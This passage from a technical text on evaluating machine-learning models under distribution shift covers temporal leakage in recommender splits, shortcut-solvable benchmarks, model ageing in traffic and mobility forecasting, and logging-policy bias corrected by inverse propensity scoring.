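Luca and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their claim that deep-learning models do worse on novel trips than a Markov chain, a simple model that counts how often people went from each place to each other place. Five datasets and three overlap measures give 15 comparisons in the 0–20% bin. The Markov chain beat all five deep models in two of them (Porto taxis under the Jaccard measure and Foursquare Tokyo under overlap from the end), and STAN, usually the strongest deep model, beat the Markov chain in the other 13. It is safer to conclude that the Markov chain comes surprisingly close on some datasets, such as Foursquare New York, where it scored 24.5%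 overall, only 1.4 points below DeepMove.

They recommend reporting accuracy separately for familiar and novel trips, and always including a Markov chain as a baseline. They also tried to improve predictions by re-ranking each model's guesses using general regularities of human movement, such as people's preference for short distances. The largest relative gain on low-overlap trips was 96%, but that only raised a basic neural network's accuracy from 2.6% to 5.1%.

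A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues, 2024), shows why novel trips are hard to predict and what can help. It compared three models using GPS records from Boston, New York and Seattle, and tested them on the most recent 20% of each person's trajectories. One model used only the person's own past movements, another used everyone's movements from the same starting point, and the third combined the two, relying more on everyone's movements when the person's own next move was hard to predict.

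On trips with at most 20% overlap with the training data, measured by the longest common sub-trajectory, the individual model's accuracy at five was 0.000 in all three cities, while the collective model's was roughly 40% to 47%. On trips with at least 80% overlap, the individual model was about 97% accurate. A team that tested mostly on routine trips would conclude that personal history is enough and see no reason to build the collective model that newcomers depend on. Over the full test sets, the mixed model beat the individual one by a relative 12% to 15%. When the pandemic disrupted routines, the individual model's accuracy in New York fell to 29.0% by July and August 2020, compared with 57.0% for the mixed model.

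The choice of test cases can matter as much as the division between training and test data. In the benchmark of *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), 54.1% of the correct answers were places the person had visited before, and the test excluded people who did not change location during the afternoon. Models had to rank 100 candidate places, one of them correct, whereas a real app may have to rank thousands. A short list can inflate a model's score. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) calculated that an item a model ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 still has more than a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 if it competes only with 100 items drawn at random. Harder competitors reduce this effect, so the figure applies to randomly drawn candidates and not to every benchmark with a short list.

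### Leave-one-out splits and leakage from the future

When researchers split each user's history at a separate date, one user's test period can come before another's training period. This problem is widespread in recommendation, where many researchers use the leave-one-out split. They hold out each user's last interaction for testing, often use the second-to-last for validation, and train on everything else. The model therefore trains on choices that other users made after the interaction it is tested on.

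Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, use three users to explain what researchers call temporal leakage. Suppose Anna last rated a film in 2015. Ben's ratings overlap with hers and continue until 2018. Carla joined in 2016, and her ratings overlap with Ben's later ones. Most recommendation models use collaborative filtering, which infers a person's tastes from people with similar histories. Such a model can link Anna to Ben and Ben to Carla, and then predict Anna's choice in 2015 using films that came out afterwards, which no live system could have done.

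To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues took ten years of data from each of four sources: MovieLens film ratings, Yelp reviews of local businesses, Amazon music reviews, and Amazon electronics reviews. They tested four common models on the same test cases each time, drawn from users whose last interaction fell in year 5. The first training set stopped at the end of year 5, and each later one added another year, up to year 10.

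With the extra years, all four models began to recommend items that did not yet exist at the time of the test case. On MovieLens, these items made up at most 1.6% of the top-20 recommendations. With all ten years of Yelp data, the share was 8.4% for a neural model called NeuMF. On Amazon music, it was 11.9% for SASRec, a model that reads a user's history as a sequence.

The leaked information raised some scores and lowered others. The hit rate, the share of test cases with the right item in the top 20, changed by between −38% and +66% relative to the first run. Later data can raise the hit rate by revealing which items and tastes go together. They can also lower it, because a recommendation for an item that does not exist yet takes up a place in the list and can never be correct.

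The ranking of the models changed too. On MovieLens, LightGCN came last of the four in the first run, second with one extra year, last again with two, and second with all five. The top model stayed the same on MovieLens (SASRec) and Yelp (LightGCN), and changed only on the two Amazon datasets. Those had just 829 and 652 test cases, so chance may explain some of the changes.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. The first run still contains some leakage, because it trains on interactions from late in year 5 and tests on some from early in that year. Each extra year also enlarges the training set, which grew more than sixfold on Amazon music, so part of any gain may come from having more data. The leave-one-out score is still an unreliable estimate of deployed performance, because a live system could not have had the data from those extra years.

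Hidasi and Czapp found an overlap similar to the one in the mobility trajectories. They measured what share of the item-to-item steps in a test set also occur in the training set. On two large shopping datasets, this share was clearly higher under leave-one-out than when the test data came from a later period. On a third dataset, which covered only 18 days, the two splits gave similar shares. Leave-one-out makes the test easier when the data covers enough time for behaviour to change.

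Test and training data can share patterns that no user produced. Many ratings in the MovieLens data have the same timestamp as another rating by the same user, and the files are sorted by item number. Two people who rated the same three films in different orders can therefore end up with identical sequences. A model that learns the order of the file does well on a test set drawn from the same file. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for checking recommendation datasets, reports that shuffling events with equal timestamps lowered the SASRec model's leave-one-out scores by 8% to 9.5% on three rating datasets, but had no such effect when all the test data came after a fixed date.

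In *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, Sun (2023) examined 88 papers from three years of the field's main conference and found that 59.1% used either a random split or leave-one-out. Sun notes that such splits also weaken the simplest baseline, which recommends whatever is popular. Real bestseller lists cover the past week or month, but a researcher who ignores dates has to count popularity over the whole dataset, which may span a decade. According to an earlier study that Sun cites, counting popularity as real sites do improved this baseline by at least 70% on MovieLens. A new model can therefore look like a large advance partly because the baseline it is compared with recommends items that are no longer popular.

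### Leave-one-out against a global temporal split

The usual remedy is a global temporal split, in which all training data precede one date and all test data follow it. Volodkevich and colleagues scored SASRec models under both splits. For the temporal split, they put the latest 10% of interactions after the cut-off date and tested on each user's last interaction. The scores below are NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct item ranks higher in the top ten.

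| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Global temporal split | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.186 | 0.091 | −51% |
| MovieLens-20M (films) | 0.160 | 0.084 | −48% |
| Zvuk (music streaming) | 0.259 | 0.153 | −41% |
| Amazon Beauty (reviews) | 0.057 | 0.035 | −39% |
| Diginetica (shopping) | 0.166 | 0.144 | −13% |
| Dressipi (fashion) | 0.132 | 0.134 | +2% |

These gaps can't be attributed to leakage alone, because the two splits also differ in their test users, test periods and training data. Widespread leakage also doesn't always come with a large gap. In the Diginetica dataset, 89% of leave-one-out test cases were open to leakage, but scores on the two splits differed by only 13%. The dataset covers just five months, so later data may add little to what earlier data already contain.

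For a team choosing between models, the models' ranking matters more than their exact scores. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) compared the model rankings produced by different splits. Of 75 recent papers they examined on sequential recommendation, which predicts a user's next item from the order of earlier ones, 77.3% used leave-one-out. They trained three standard models on eight datasets, with more than 100 settings for each model, and scored every version under several splits.

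The reference was a global temporal split with "successive" testing. The model predicts each of a user's interactions after the cut-off date in turn, using all of that user's earlier interactions as input. This resembles a live service, which can use a user's latest clicks even if nobody has retrained the model since last week. The next table shows the Kendall correlation between each alternative's ranking of the models and the reference ranking. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column converts it into the share of model pairs that the two tests put in opposite orders, assuming no ties.

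| What the test asks the model to predict | Kendall correlation with the reference (NDCG@10) | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| One random interaction after the cut-off | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| The user's last interaction after the cut-off | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| The user's last interaction, whenever it happened (leave-one-out) | 0.71 | 14.5% |
| The first interaction after the cut-off | 0.62 | 19% |
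| All interactions after the cut-off, as one set | 0.43 | 28.5% |

Gusak and colleagues recommend a global temporal split with the successive, random or last interaction as the target. Leave-one-out reverses the order of about one pair in seven, a substantial error when a team is tuning a model and the candidates are close. The two worst results come from global temporal splits, so a cut-off date alone does not make an evaluation realistic. The team also has to choose test cases that match the task.

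Leave-one-out did better in a second comparison, where Gusak and colleagues ranked only the best version of each type of model. It gave nearly the same order as the three recommended tests. The correlations are also averages, and on MovieLens-20M leave-one-out agreed with the reference better than testing on the last interaction after the cut-off did. More fundamentally, the reference is an offline test that Gusak and colleagues judged closest to production, so agreement with it is evidence of realism only to the extent that their judgement is right.

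### Benchmarks that a simple rule can solve

A benchmark with a clean temporal split may not require the abilities it is meant to measure. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, tested this with a method that involves no training. It links one item to another if any user in the training data went directly from the first to the second. To recommend items, it starts from only the user's last one or two items, follows the links a few steps, and ranks the items it reaches mainly by how similar their text descriptions are. Items one step away get a small bonus for frequent links.

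This heuristic had the highest NDCG@10 on all four Amazon review datasets in the study, ahead of seven learned models. It beat the best of them by 38% on Sports and 44% on CDs. Across 14 datasets, it came first on five (the four Amazon datasets and a fashion dataset from H&M) and second on another five. Han and colleagues found Amazon review data in 86.6% of the 94 recent papers on generative recommendation they surveyed, which means much of the field's evidence comes from such data.

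Han and colleagues suggest three properties that make a dataset easy in this way. Each item may lead to only a few others, which leaves a short list of candidates. Neighbouring items may have similar descriptions, which makes the list easy to rank. The last item or two may contain most of the useful information, so a longer history adds little. On Amazon Beauty, for instance, SASRec found the right item in its top ten for 6.21% of test cases with the full history and 5.98% with only the last item.

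The heuristic did poorly on datasets where these properties were weak. On MovieLens-1M, where an average item leads to 79 others and longer histories help, it scored 9.4% against SASRec's 14.2%. On MIND, a news dataset, the best learned model scored more than twice as high as the heuristic. Even on Amazon Beauty, the heuristic and the learned models tended to be right on different cases, and the learned models did better when the correct item was more than three steps away.

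As with Models A and B, the ranking depends on the mix of cases, so the results do not show that the learned models are poor. If a shop's customers usually buy something close to their last purchase, the heuristic may work well. But a shop that wants to serve customers with long and varied histories could choose the wrong model by relying on the same benchmark.

Temporal leakage does not explain the heuristic's success. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison under a global temporal split on six datasets, and the heuristic found the right item in its top ten more often than any learned model on five of them. The exception was again MovieLens-1M. On Amazon Beauty, the heuristic's score fell from 7.9% to 3.3% and SASRec's fell from 6.2% to 2.1%, so the stricter split lowered both scores far more than it reduced the heuristic's lead.

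### What a strict temporal split costs

A global temporal split also has disadvantages, which are sometimes serious enough to justify another choice. It can only test users who were active after the cut-off. In Gusak and colleagues' eight datasets, between 10% and 44% of users remained in the test set, whereas leave-one-out kept them all. If users are independent and equally informative, a test with a tenth of them has a confidence interval about 3.2 times as wide, which makes small differences between models hard to detect.

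Moving the cut-off earlier brings in more users but lengthens the test period. Ji and colleagues themselves raise this problem with a single cut-off, because tastes and items can change during a long test. In MovieLens-1M, an extreme case, users submitted most of the ratings early, so the last 10% of interactions cover 76% of the timeline, or more than two years. A service that retrains its model every week would never use one that was two years out of date, so the test includes a shift that the service would not face.

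The split can also change which users and items are in the test. Volodkevich and colleagues found that when the cut-off was set at the last 10% of interactions, all test users in Diginetica and Dressipi were new, as were 82.6% in MovieLens-20M. That suits a test of how a model serves new users, but it would misrepresent a service with mostly regular customers. Researchers also often remove new items from the test. When Volodkevich and colleagues kept them in the Dressipi data, where they made up a third of the targets, SASRec's score fell from 0.134 to 0.097. The lower score is more relevant if the shop adds new clothes every week.

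The first interaction after the cut-off is a poor test case. The cut-off usually falls while a user is away, so the next interaction starts a new session. In the Zvuk music data, Gusak and colleagues found a median gap of 14 seconds between consecutive tracks, but four days before the first track after the cut-off. A test on those first tracks measures how well the model predicts what people play when they come back, which is harder than predicting the next song in a session and comes up much less often.

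Holding back recent data for validation as well as testing makes the model's training data even older. On Amazon Beauty, retraining SASRec on both the training and validation data raised its score in the successive test from 0.022 to 0.040. A team that skipped this retraining would underestimate the performance of a system it plans to train on all the data available at launch.

Ji and colleagues propose moving through the data in chronological order, updating the model and testing it at chosen times using only the data available by then. A version that needs less computation trains on the past few weeks, tests on the next one, and moves the window forward. This spreads the test cases over many dates and keeps the model about as up to date as it would be in use. However, it requires repeated training, and many published models do not support incremental updates.

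The right test period depends on when the model will launch. Before a June release, the transport team could have trained on data up to the previous June and tested on that July and August, keeping people who had few trips. The test would have included last summer's visitors, and the team could have scored the model on them separately and reweighted the result. The test would still have missed the employer's move, which had not yet happened.

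### Test prompts for language models

Test questions for general-purpose language models can also differ from real use, because the people who write them are often not the people who will use the model. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with the climate questions people asked chatbots in real conversations. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts, while users wanted broader, more practical knowledge and structured explanations. The comparison does not show how much worse models do on the real questions. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) sets up a more direct test with WildChat, a collection of a million real queries from April 2023 to May 2024. It trains models on the prompts up to a given month to imitate a system that will receive later ones, and it also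 compares user groups and regions. Test sets built from real conversations have biases too. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) argues that public collections of prompts over-represent software developers, so a model that does well on them may still serve people in other jobs poorly.

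## Changes in the world after the data were collected

A test set starts to go out of date as soon as the team stops collecting data. Even a global temporal split covers only the changes that happened during the period of data collection. If a team collects data until December, launches in June and keeps the same model for a year, the cases users bring will be six to eighteen months newer than the newest test case.

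### Drift, breaks, seasons and new places

Gradual drift can produce all three kinds of shift. If an app's users slowly become older but people of a given age travel as before, that is covariate shift. If some research fields grow faster than others, a model that sorts papers by field faces label shift. Words can also change their associations. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "neural network attack", which was once popular mainly in computer security and then spread to machine learning. The same paper title now indicates a different field, which is concept shift. *Wild-Time* also describes a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the true incidence in 2013.

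Sudden breaks, such as a new bridge or a lockdown, mainly cause concept shift, as the employer's move did. In a lockdown, someone who leaves home on a Tuesday morning is probably going to the supermarket rather than the office. Breaks usually change the mix of inputs too, because some people stop travelling.

Seasonal changes recur, so a team can prepare for them. If a model receives the date as an input, a change of season is covariate shift, as in the Santa hat example. A full year of training data gives such a model examples of every season.

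Using a model in a new place usually causes covariate shift, often with inputs that never occurred in the source data. It also causes concept shift when the inputs leave out something that differs between the places. For example, two junctions in different cities can look identical on a map and in the sensor data, even though drivers give way more readily in one city than in the other.

### Traffic forecasts one year later

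Researchers usually test traffic-forecasting models on data that span about three months, with the test period directly after the training period. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also tested such models a year later, using four standard datasets of traffic flow on California highways (PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08) and readings from the same sensors for the same calendar dates in the following year. For PEMS08, they developed the models on readings from 1 July to 19 August 2016, tested them on 20–31 August 2016, and then tested the same models on the same dates in 2017, which controls for the season.

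Each model receives the last 12 readings and forecasts the next 12. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and measured flow. Most of the leading models are graph neural networks, which forecast each sensor's traffic from its own readings and those of related sensors. Graph WaveNet, for instance, learns from the training data which sensors are related. STONE is one of a smaller group of models designed to rely only on relations that stay the same when conditions change.

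| Dataset | Graph WaveNet, training year | Graph WaveNet, a year later | STONE, training year | STONE, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (2018 to 2019) | 14.37 | 16.14 | 17.29 | 23.52 |
| PEMS04 (2018 to 2019) | 18.53 | 33.16 | 22.50 | 26.37 |
| PEMS07 (2017 to 2018) | 20.10 | 33.52 | 24.95 | 27.05 |
| PEMS08 (2016 to 2017) | 14.55 | 34.86 | 17.81 | 17.82 |

Graph WaveNet's error more than doubled on PEMS08 but rose by only 12% on PEMS03. The time between training and use was a year in both cases, so a model's age alone does not determine how much its error grows.

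The models' ranking on PEMS08 also changed. In 2016 the best of the leading models was STAEformer, a transformer-based model, with an error of 13.44 against STONE's 17.81. A year later STAEformer's error was 32.96, while STONE's was almost unchanged at 17.82. A team that chose STAEformer based on the 2016 test would have had almost twice STONE's error a year later.

However, STONE's advantage depends on the measure. Its mean percentage error on PEMS08 rose from 17.3% to 34.3% and was higher than STAEformer's in both years (9.1% and 28.9%). Percentage error gives more weight to quiet periods, since an error of ten vehicles is 5% of 200 but 50% of 20. STONE may therefore have become worse at quiet times and better at busy ones. On PEMS03, where the leading models lost little accuracy, STONE had the higher absolute error in both years.

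Another reason for caution about STONE's group of models is that the table may contain a mistake. The published errors of two others in the group, CauSTG and CaST, both rise by exactly 4.00 on PEMS08, and their root-mean-square errors both rise by exactly 5.00, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

### Why the graph models lost accuracy

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to changes in how sensors relate to one another. Using dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between time series, they found that individual sensors' patterns had stayed much the same between the two years. They found a larger change using a version of Kendall's correlation, which roughly measures whether a sensor that was busier than its neighbour is still busier. On PEMS03 the relations had changed only slightly, which fits the small rise in error there.

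Their other evidence comes from an LSTM, a neural network that in this study forecasts each sensor's traffic only from its own past readings. Of the 13 models in the detailed results, only one, evidently the LSTM, kept a nearly constant error on PEMS04 (23.42 in 2018 and 24.26 in 2019). It was less accurate than Graph WaveNet in the training year but clearly more accurate a year later. Its steady error makes it unlikely that traffic in 2019 was simply harder to forecast.

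For a model that uses neighbouring sensors, changed relations between sensors can be both covariate shift, because some combinations of readings are new, and concept shift, because a jam at one sensor may no longer predict the same flow at another. The LSTM does not use readings from neighbouring sensors, so it cannot benefit from these relations, but changes in them do not make it less accurate.

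The results do not show what changed on the roads. Wang and colleagues mention new highways and shopping centres as possible causes but do not trace the errors to particular ones. A mistake in matching sensors between the two years' files would produce a similar pattern, because it would increase the graph models' errors and probably leave the LSTM's almost unchanged.

They also propose a remedy that learns several graphs of sensor relations and mixes them to suit current conditions. It cut Graph WaveNet's later error from 34.86 to 17.14 on PEMS08 and from 33.16 to 26.01 on PEMS04, though the PEMS04 error is still higher than the LSTM's.

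In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the models on New York traffic speeds from March to May 2019 and tested them on speeds from mid-May to August in each year from 2019 to 2022.

| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.77 | 6.79 | 7.41 | 5.99 |
| STAEformer | 4.70 | 6.15 | 7.16 | 6.02 |
| MTGNN (another graph model) | 4.72 | 6.54 | 8.15 | 6.67 |
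| LSTM | 5.19 | 4.50 | 6.07 | 5.54 |

Of the four models, the LSTM had the highest error in 2019 and the lowest in every later year. It even did better in 2020 than in 2019, possibly because speeds vary less on emptier streets. All four models did better in 2022 than in 2021, so error does not always grow with age. Traffic may have partly returned to its pre-pandemic patterns by 2022.

### New cities and new weather

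An automated driving system may be used somewhere other than where its training data were collected. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. Each scene lasts ten seconds, and a model is given the first five to predict where the surrounding vehicles will go in the next five. The training scenes all come from Moscow in dry weather. One test set has the same conditions, and the other comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and includes rain or snow.

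The models may propose up to five paths for a vehicle, and one measure of error is the average distance between the true path and the closest proposal. For an ensemble of five models that learned to imitate recorded driving directly, this error rose by 31%, from 0.777 in dry Moscow to 1.014 in the new cities. The error at the end of the five seconds rose by 39%, from 1.636 to 2.278. For a second type of model, which represents the probabilities of whole paths, the two errors rose by 26% and 34%.

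The size of the increase depended on the destination. On a different set of new places (Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin), the error of the closest path rose by only 16% for the first type of model and 9% for the second. Performance in one new city is therefore a poor guide to performance in the next. It is also impossible to separate the effect of place from the effect of weather in these results, because both differ between the test sets.

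Pooling scenes from familiar and new conditions hides much of the increase in error. The first ensemble's error on the combined Moscow, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor data was 0.824, close to its Moscow score, because only about a fifth of the scenes came from the new conditions. A company about to launch in Ann Arbor needs a separate error figure for the new conditions.

Malinin and colleagues used weather data to test how models perform when the season and climate change. They trained models on data from September to early April in tropical, dry and mild climates, and tested them on data from mid-May to early July in snowy and polar climates. The typical temperature error rose from 1.5 °C on test data from the training conditions to 2.4 °C in the new ones, and accuracy at predicting the type of precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. Part of that fall in accuracy reflects a change in how often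 each type occurred. Always guessing the most common type would have been right 37.9% of the time in the original conditions and 30.0% in the new ones.

### The pandemic and people's movements

The pandemic suddenly changed how people travel. As described earlier, Bontorin and colleagues found that a model based on personal routines lost much of its accuracy in New York in 2020. *MotiveMob* compares the pandemic with an ordinary change of season. It compared the days its system generated with real days in Tokyo from the training period and two later periods, both for the 25 people in the training data and for 50 others.

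The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and real distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they do not overlap. The figures below are for the joint distribution of when and where people check in.

| People | January–October 2019 | November 2019–February 2020 | April–October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.366 | 0.430 | 0.549 |
| Not in the training data | 0.450 | 0.514 | 0.606 |

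For the original 25 people, moving to the pandemic period increased the divergence by 0.183, about three times as much as moving to the ordinary winter. Moving to people the system had not seen before, within the training period, increased it by 0.084, less than half as much as the pandemic did.

These figures measure how much sets of check-ins differ, not how accurate predictions are, and part of the increase may come from smaller samples. For the original people, the study had only 392 real days from the pandemic period, less than half as many as from the first period. When fewer days are spread over many times and places, two sets of check-ins can look less alike even if behaviour has not changed. The results also varied between aspects of movement. For the time between the original people's check-ins, the divergence was slightly lower in the pandemic (0.0147) than in the preceding winter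 (0.0161).

### New users and later years in recommendation

Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, made a similar comparison for shopping. They merged Amazon reviews from all product categories into one history per user, for about 54 million users, and trained models on the pre-2020 interactions of a sample of 100,000 users. They then tested the models on both these users and users outside the training data, before and after the cut-off. The table shows how often SASRec, the sequence model from the previous section, and BERT4Rec, a related model, included the right product in their top ten recommendations.

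| Test cases | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Known users, before 2020 | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| New users, before 2020 | 26.2% | 17.8% |
| Known users, after the cut-off | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| New users, after the cut-off | 6.7% | 2.8% |

Both models lost far more accuracy when tested on a later period than when tested on new users. After the cut-off, they did no better on known users than on new ones. SASRec was more than twice as accurate as BERT4Rec in the later period, although the two look equally good in the first row. With a list of 100 recommendations, BERT4Rec did better, finding the right product for 17.8% of known users' later interactions, compared with 11.0% for SASRec.

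New products explain part of the loss. In the data for new users, only 60% of the candidate products appeared in the training catalogue. These models represent each product by an identification number, so training gives them no information about products outside that catalogue. Reweighting a test set cannot correct for new products, or any other group, missing from it. Goel and colleagues suggest adding information such as product descriptions, which would let a model connect new products to similar old ones.

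The comparison over time is imperfect because the two periods use different kinds of test cases. Before 2020, the test uses only each user's last interaction, but afterwards it uses all of them. The paper's appendix describes ranking each correct product against 100 sampled alternatives, but these scores cannot have come from that method, because the correct product would then have reached the top 100 almost every time.

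### Broader measurements of ageing

The benchmark by Yao and colleagues covers six tasks and uses a fixed date to separate training data from later test data. Accuracy at classifying yearbook portraits by sex fell from 98.0% on held-out portraits from before 1970 to 79.5% on later ones. Accuracy at identifying land use from satellite images fell less, from 58.1% to 54.1%. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the published results for standard training imply an average relative drop of about 15%.

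Neither figure shows how much performance a typical model loses, because the team chose datasets for their substantial, gradual drops in performance. Even so, the decline was not always steady. Models did better on yearbook portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. No method designed to cope with change was consistently better than standard training.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, did not select datasets for their drops. They used 32 datasets on hospital delays, flight delays, weather and share prices, and excluded any with abrupt changes in the outcome. They define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on current data. For each dataset and each of four standard types of model, they simulated 20,000 deployments with random launch dates and ages. Each model trained on one year of data, and they compared its later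 error with its error at launch:

E(age) = mean squared error at that age / mean squared error at launch.

A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure does not measure how much they degraded. Some errors rose slowly, while others stayed low for a year and then rose sharply. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew. Degradation also depended on the type of model. On one dataset a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate forecasts, while a linear model remained accurate.

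A trained model does not change, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes. Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain therefore seems too strong. The relation between inputs and outcome can shift even when a plot of the outcome looks smooth. Their results do show that watching the outcome alone is not enough, which matters for the drift alarms discussed later.

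In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared how quickly simple networks, larger networks and pretrained models lost accuracy over time on yearbook portraits, product reviews and research abstracts. The models that were most accurate on data from their training period tended to decline fastest, because they relied on specific details that later changed. Pretrained models with most of their parameters frozen started with lower accuracy but declined more slowly. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) notes that even models as large as GPT-4 and Gemini did worse on data from after their training period.

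A model whose performance declines slowly can still perform poorly, as the earlier case of Model C shows. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports a real example among clinical models trained on one hospital system's records and tested at another. Performance fell by only 1.77% over eight years with a method called Maximin, the smallest drop of any method, but newly trained Maximin models had the poorest worst-case performance. The performance of a model trained only on the most recent year's data fell by 11.5% within two years.

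### Measuring ageing before launch

A team with a few years of data can estimate how its model's performance will change over time before anyone uses it. Holzinger and Colletti do this with a "drift matrix". They divide the data into periods, train a separate model for each period on all the data up to the end of that period, and score every model on every period. The next table shows an invented example for the transport app, with accuracy in per cent.

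| Training data end in | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90 | 80 | 84 |
| June | | 83 | 87 |
| September | | | 90 |

In the October–December column, accuracy falls by three points for each extra quarter of model age (90, 87, 84), and the summer column shows the same loss. The newest model scores 83% in summer, against 90% in the other two periods, so summer trips are also about seven points harder. The first row, like a plot of a single model's accuracy over time, mixes the two effects, so the March model seems to fail in summer and then recover.

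The later models in such a matrix train on more data as well as newer data, so part of their advantage may come from having more data. Vela and colleagues avoid this by giving every model exactly one year of training data. They plot relative error against model age, with separate curves for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A widening gap between the curves is a sign that the model is becoming less reliable, even if its median error stays flat.

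The team should compare candidate models at the ages they will have in use. If it plans to retrain every three months, it should compare their average performance over the first three months after training. If it expects to leave the model in place for two years, the plot has to cover at least two years, since some of Vela and colleagues' models failed only after a long period of good performance. For a launch in a new city, the team can similarly leave out one known city at a time, train on the others, and score the model on the one left out.

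Estimates of how a model performs on later data rest on fewer observations than the number of test cases suggests. Two years of quarterly data allow at most seven tests of a model on the quarter after its training data, even if each quarter has a million trips. The results also reflect only the kinds of change that occurred in those years. If one of them was a strike or a lockdown, the team should report that period separately, because averaging it with ordinary quarters would hide the best available evidence of how a sudden change affects the model's performance.

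## Logs shaped by the system that collected them

A recommendation log can contain clicks only on items the service showed, whereas a trip record shows where someone went regardless of what the transport app predicted. The rule or system that chose what to show during data collection is called the logging policy. A new recommender will show different items, so its deployed performance depends partly on clicks that users had no chance to make when the data was collected. This mismatch exists even if the users, their tastes and the catalogue stay the same.

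### Why clicks are not a sample of tastes

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the problem as exposure bias. Items that users never saw could not receive feedback, which biases both training and evaluation towards the logging policy. An item at the top of a page also gets more clicks than it would further down, so its click rate partly reflects its position.

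Users also shape the logs, because they choose what to play and what to rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues measured this effect in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012). In 2006 they asked users of Yahoo's internet radio service to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with ones the same people had entered while listening. Among the 5,400 participants with enough earlier ratings, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. When someone had rated the same song on both occasions, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came mainly from which songs people had rated. When asked, 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they very often rate songs they love, compared with 37% for songs they feel neutral about.

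In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using the same videos on both sides. Their data came from KuaiRand, a public log from a short-video app that occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one. Among the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appear in both parts of the log, people watched an average of 34% of a video when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute 73% of the gap between category averages to differences within the same videos, rather than to the recommender favouring better ones. People watched more of the same video when the recommender had picked its audience, although the video's position in the list, which the log omits, may also have contributed.

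The order of the content categories changed less between the two parts of the log than the figures themselves did. The rankings of the 38 categories by average watch time had a correlation of 0.78, and seven of the top ten were the same. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44.

### A two-item example

Suppose a shop has one recommendation slot and two items. For each visitor, the old system picked item A with 90% probability and item B with 10% probability.

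| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks per 100 showings | Share of all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 450 | 5 | 85% |
| B | 1,000 | 80 | 8 | 15% |

A common offline test hides which item each visitor clicked and has the model predict it. Suppose the old system showed item A nine times as often as item B, and visitors clicked A 5% of the time and B 8% of the time. A model that always recommends A would be right for 85% of the logged clicks, and one that always recommends B would be right for 15%. But if visitors keep clicking at the same rates, always showing B would get 800 clicks from 10,000 visits, and always showing A only 500. The test measures how well a model reproduces the log, where most clicks are on A because the old system showed it far more often.

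### Inverse propensity scoring

If the shop knows the probabilities the old system used, it can correct for them. Write π₀(a|x) for the probability that the old policy showed item a to a visitor with characteristics x, π(a|x) for the new policy's probability, and r(x, a) for the average outcome, here the chance of a click. The value of the new policy is

V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a|x) r(x, a)].

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a|x) leaves the value unchanged:

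V(π) = E[Σₐ π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) · r(x, a)].

This is the average, over showings chosen by the old policy, of the outcome times the ratio of the two probabilities. The log contains exactly such showings, so the shop can estimate the value from its n logged outcomes rᵢ:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

Statisticians call π₀ the propensity and the method inverse propensity scoring. The ratio is an importance weight like those used earlier for newcomers' trips, but it corrects the mix of items shown rather than the mix of visitors.

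For a new policy that shows B 90% of the time, a click on A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and a click on B gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The estimate is (450/9 + 80 × 9)/10,000 = 7.7%, which matches the true rate of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 8%.

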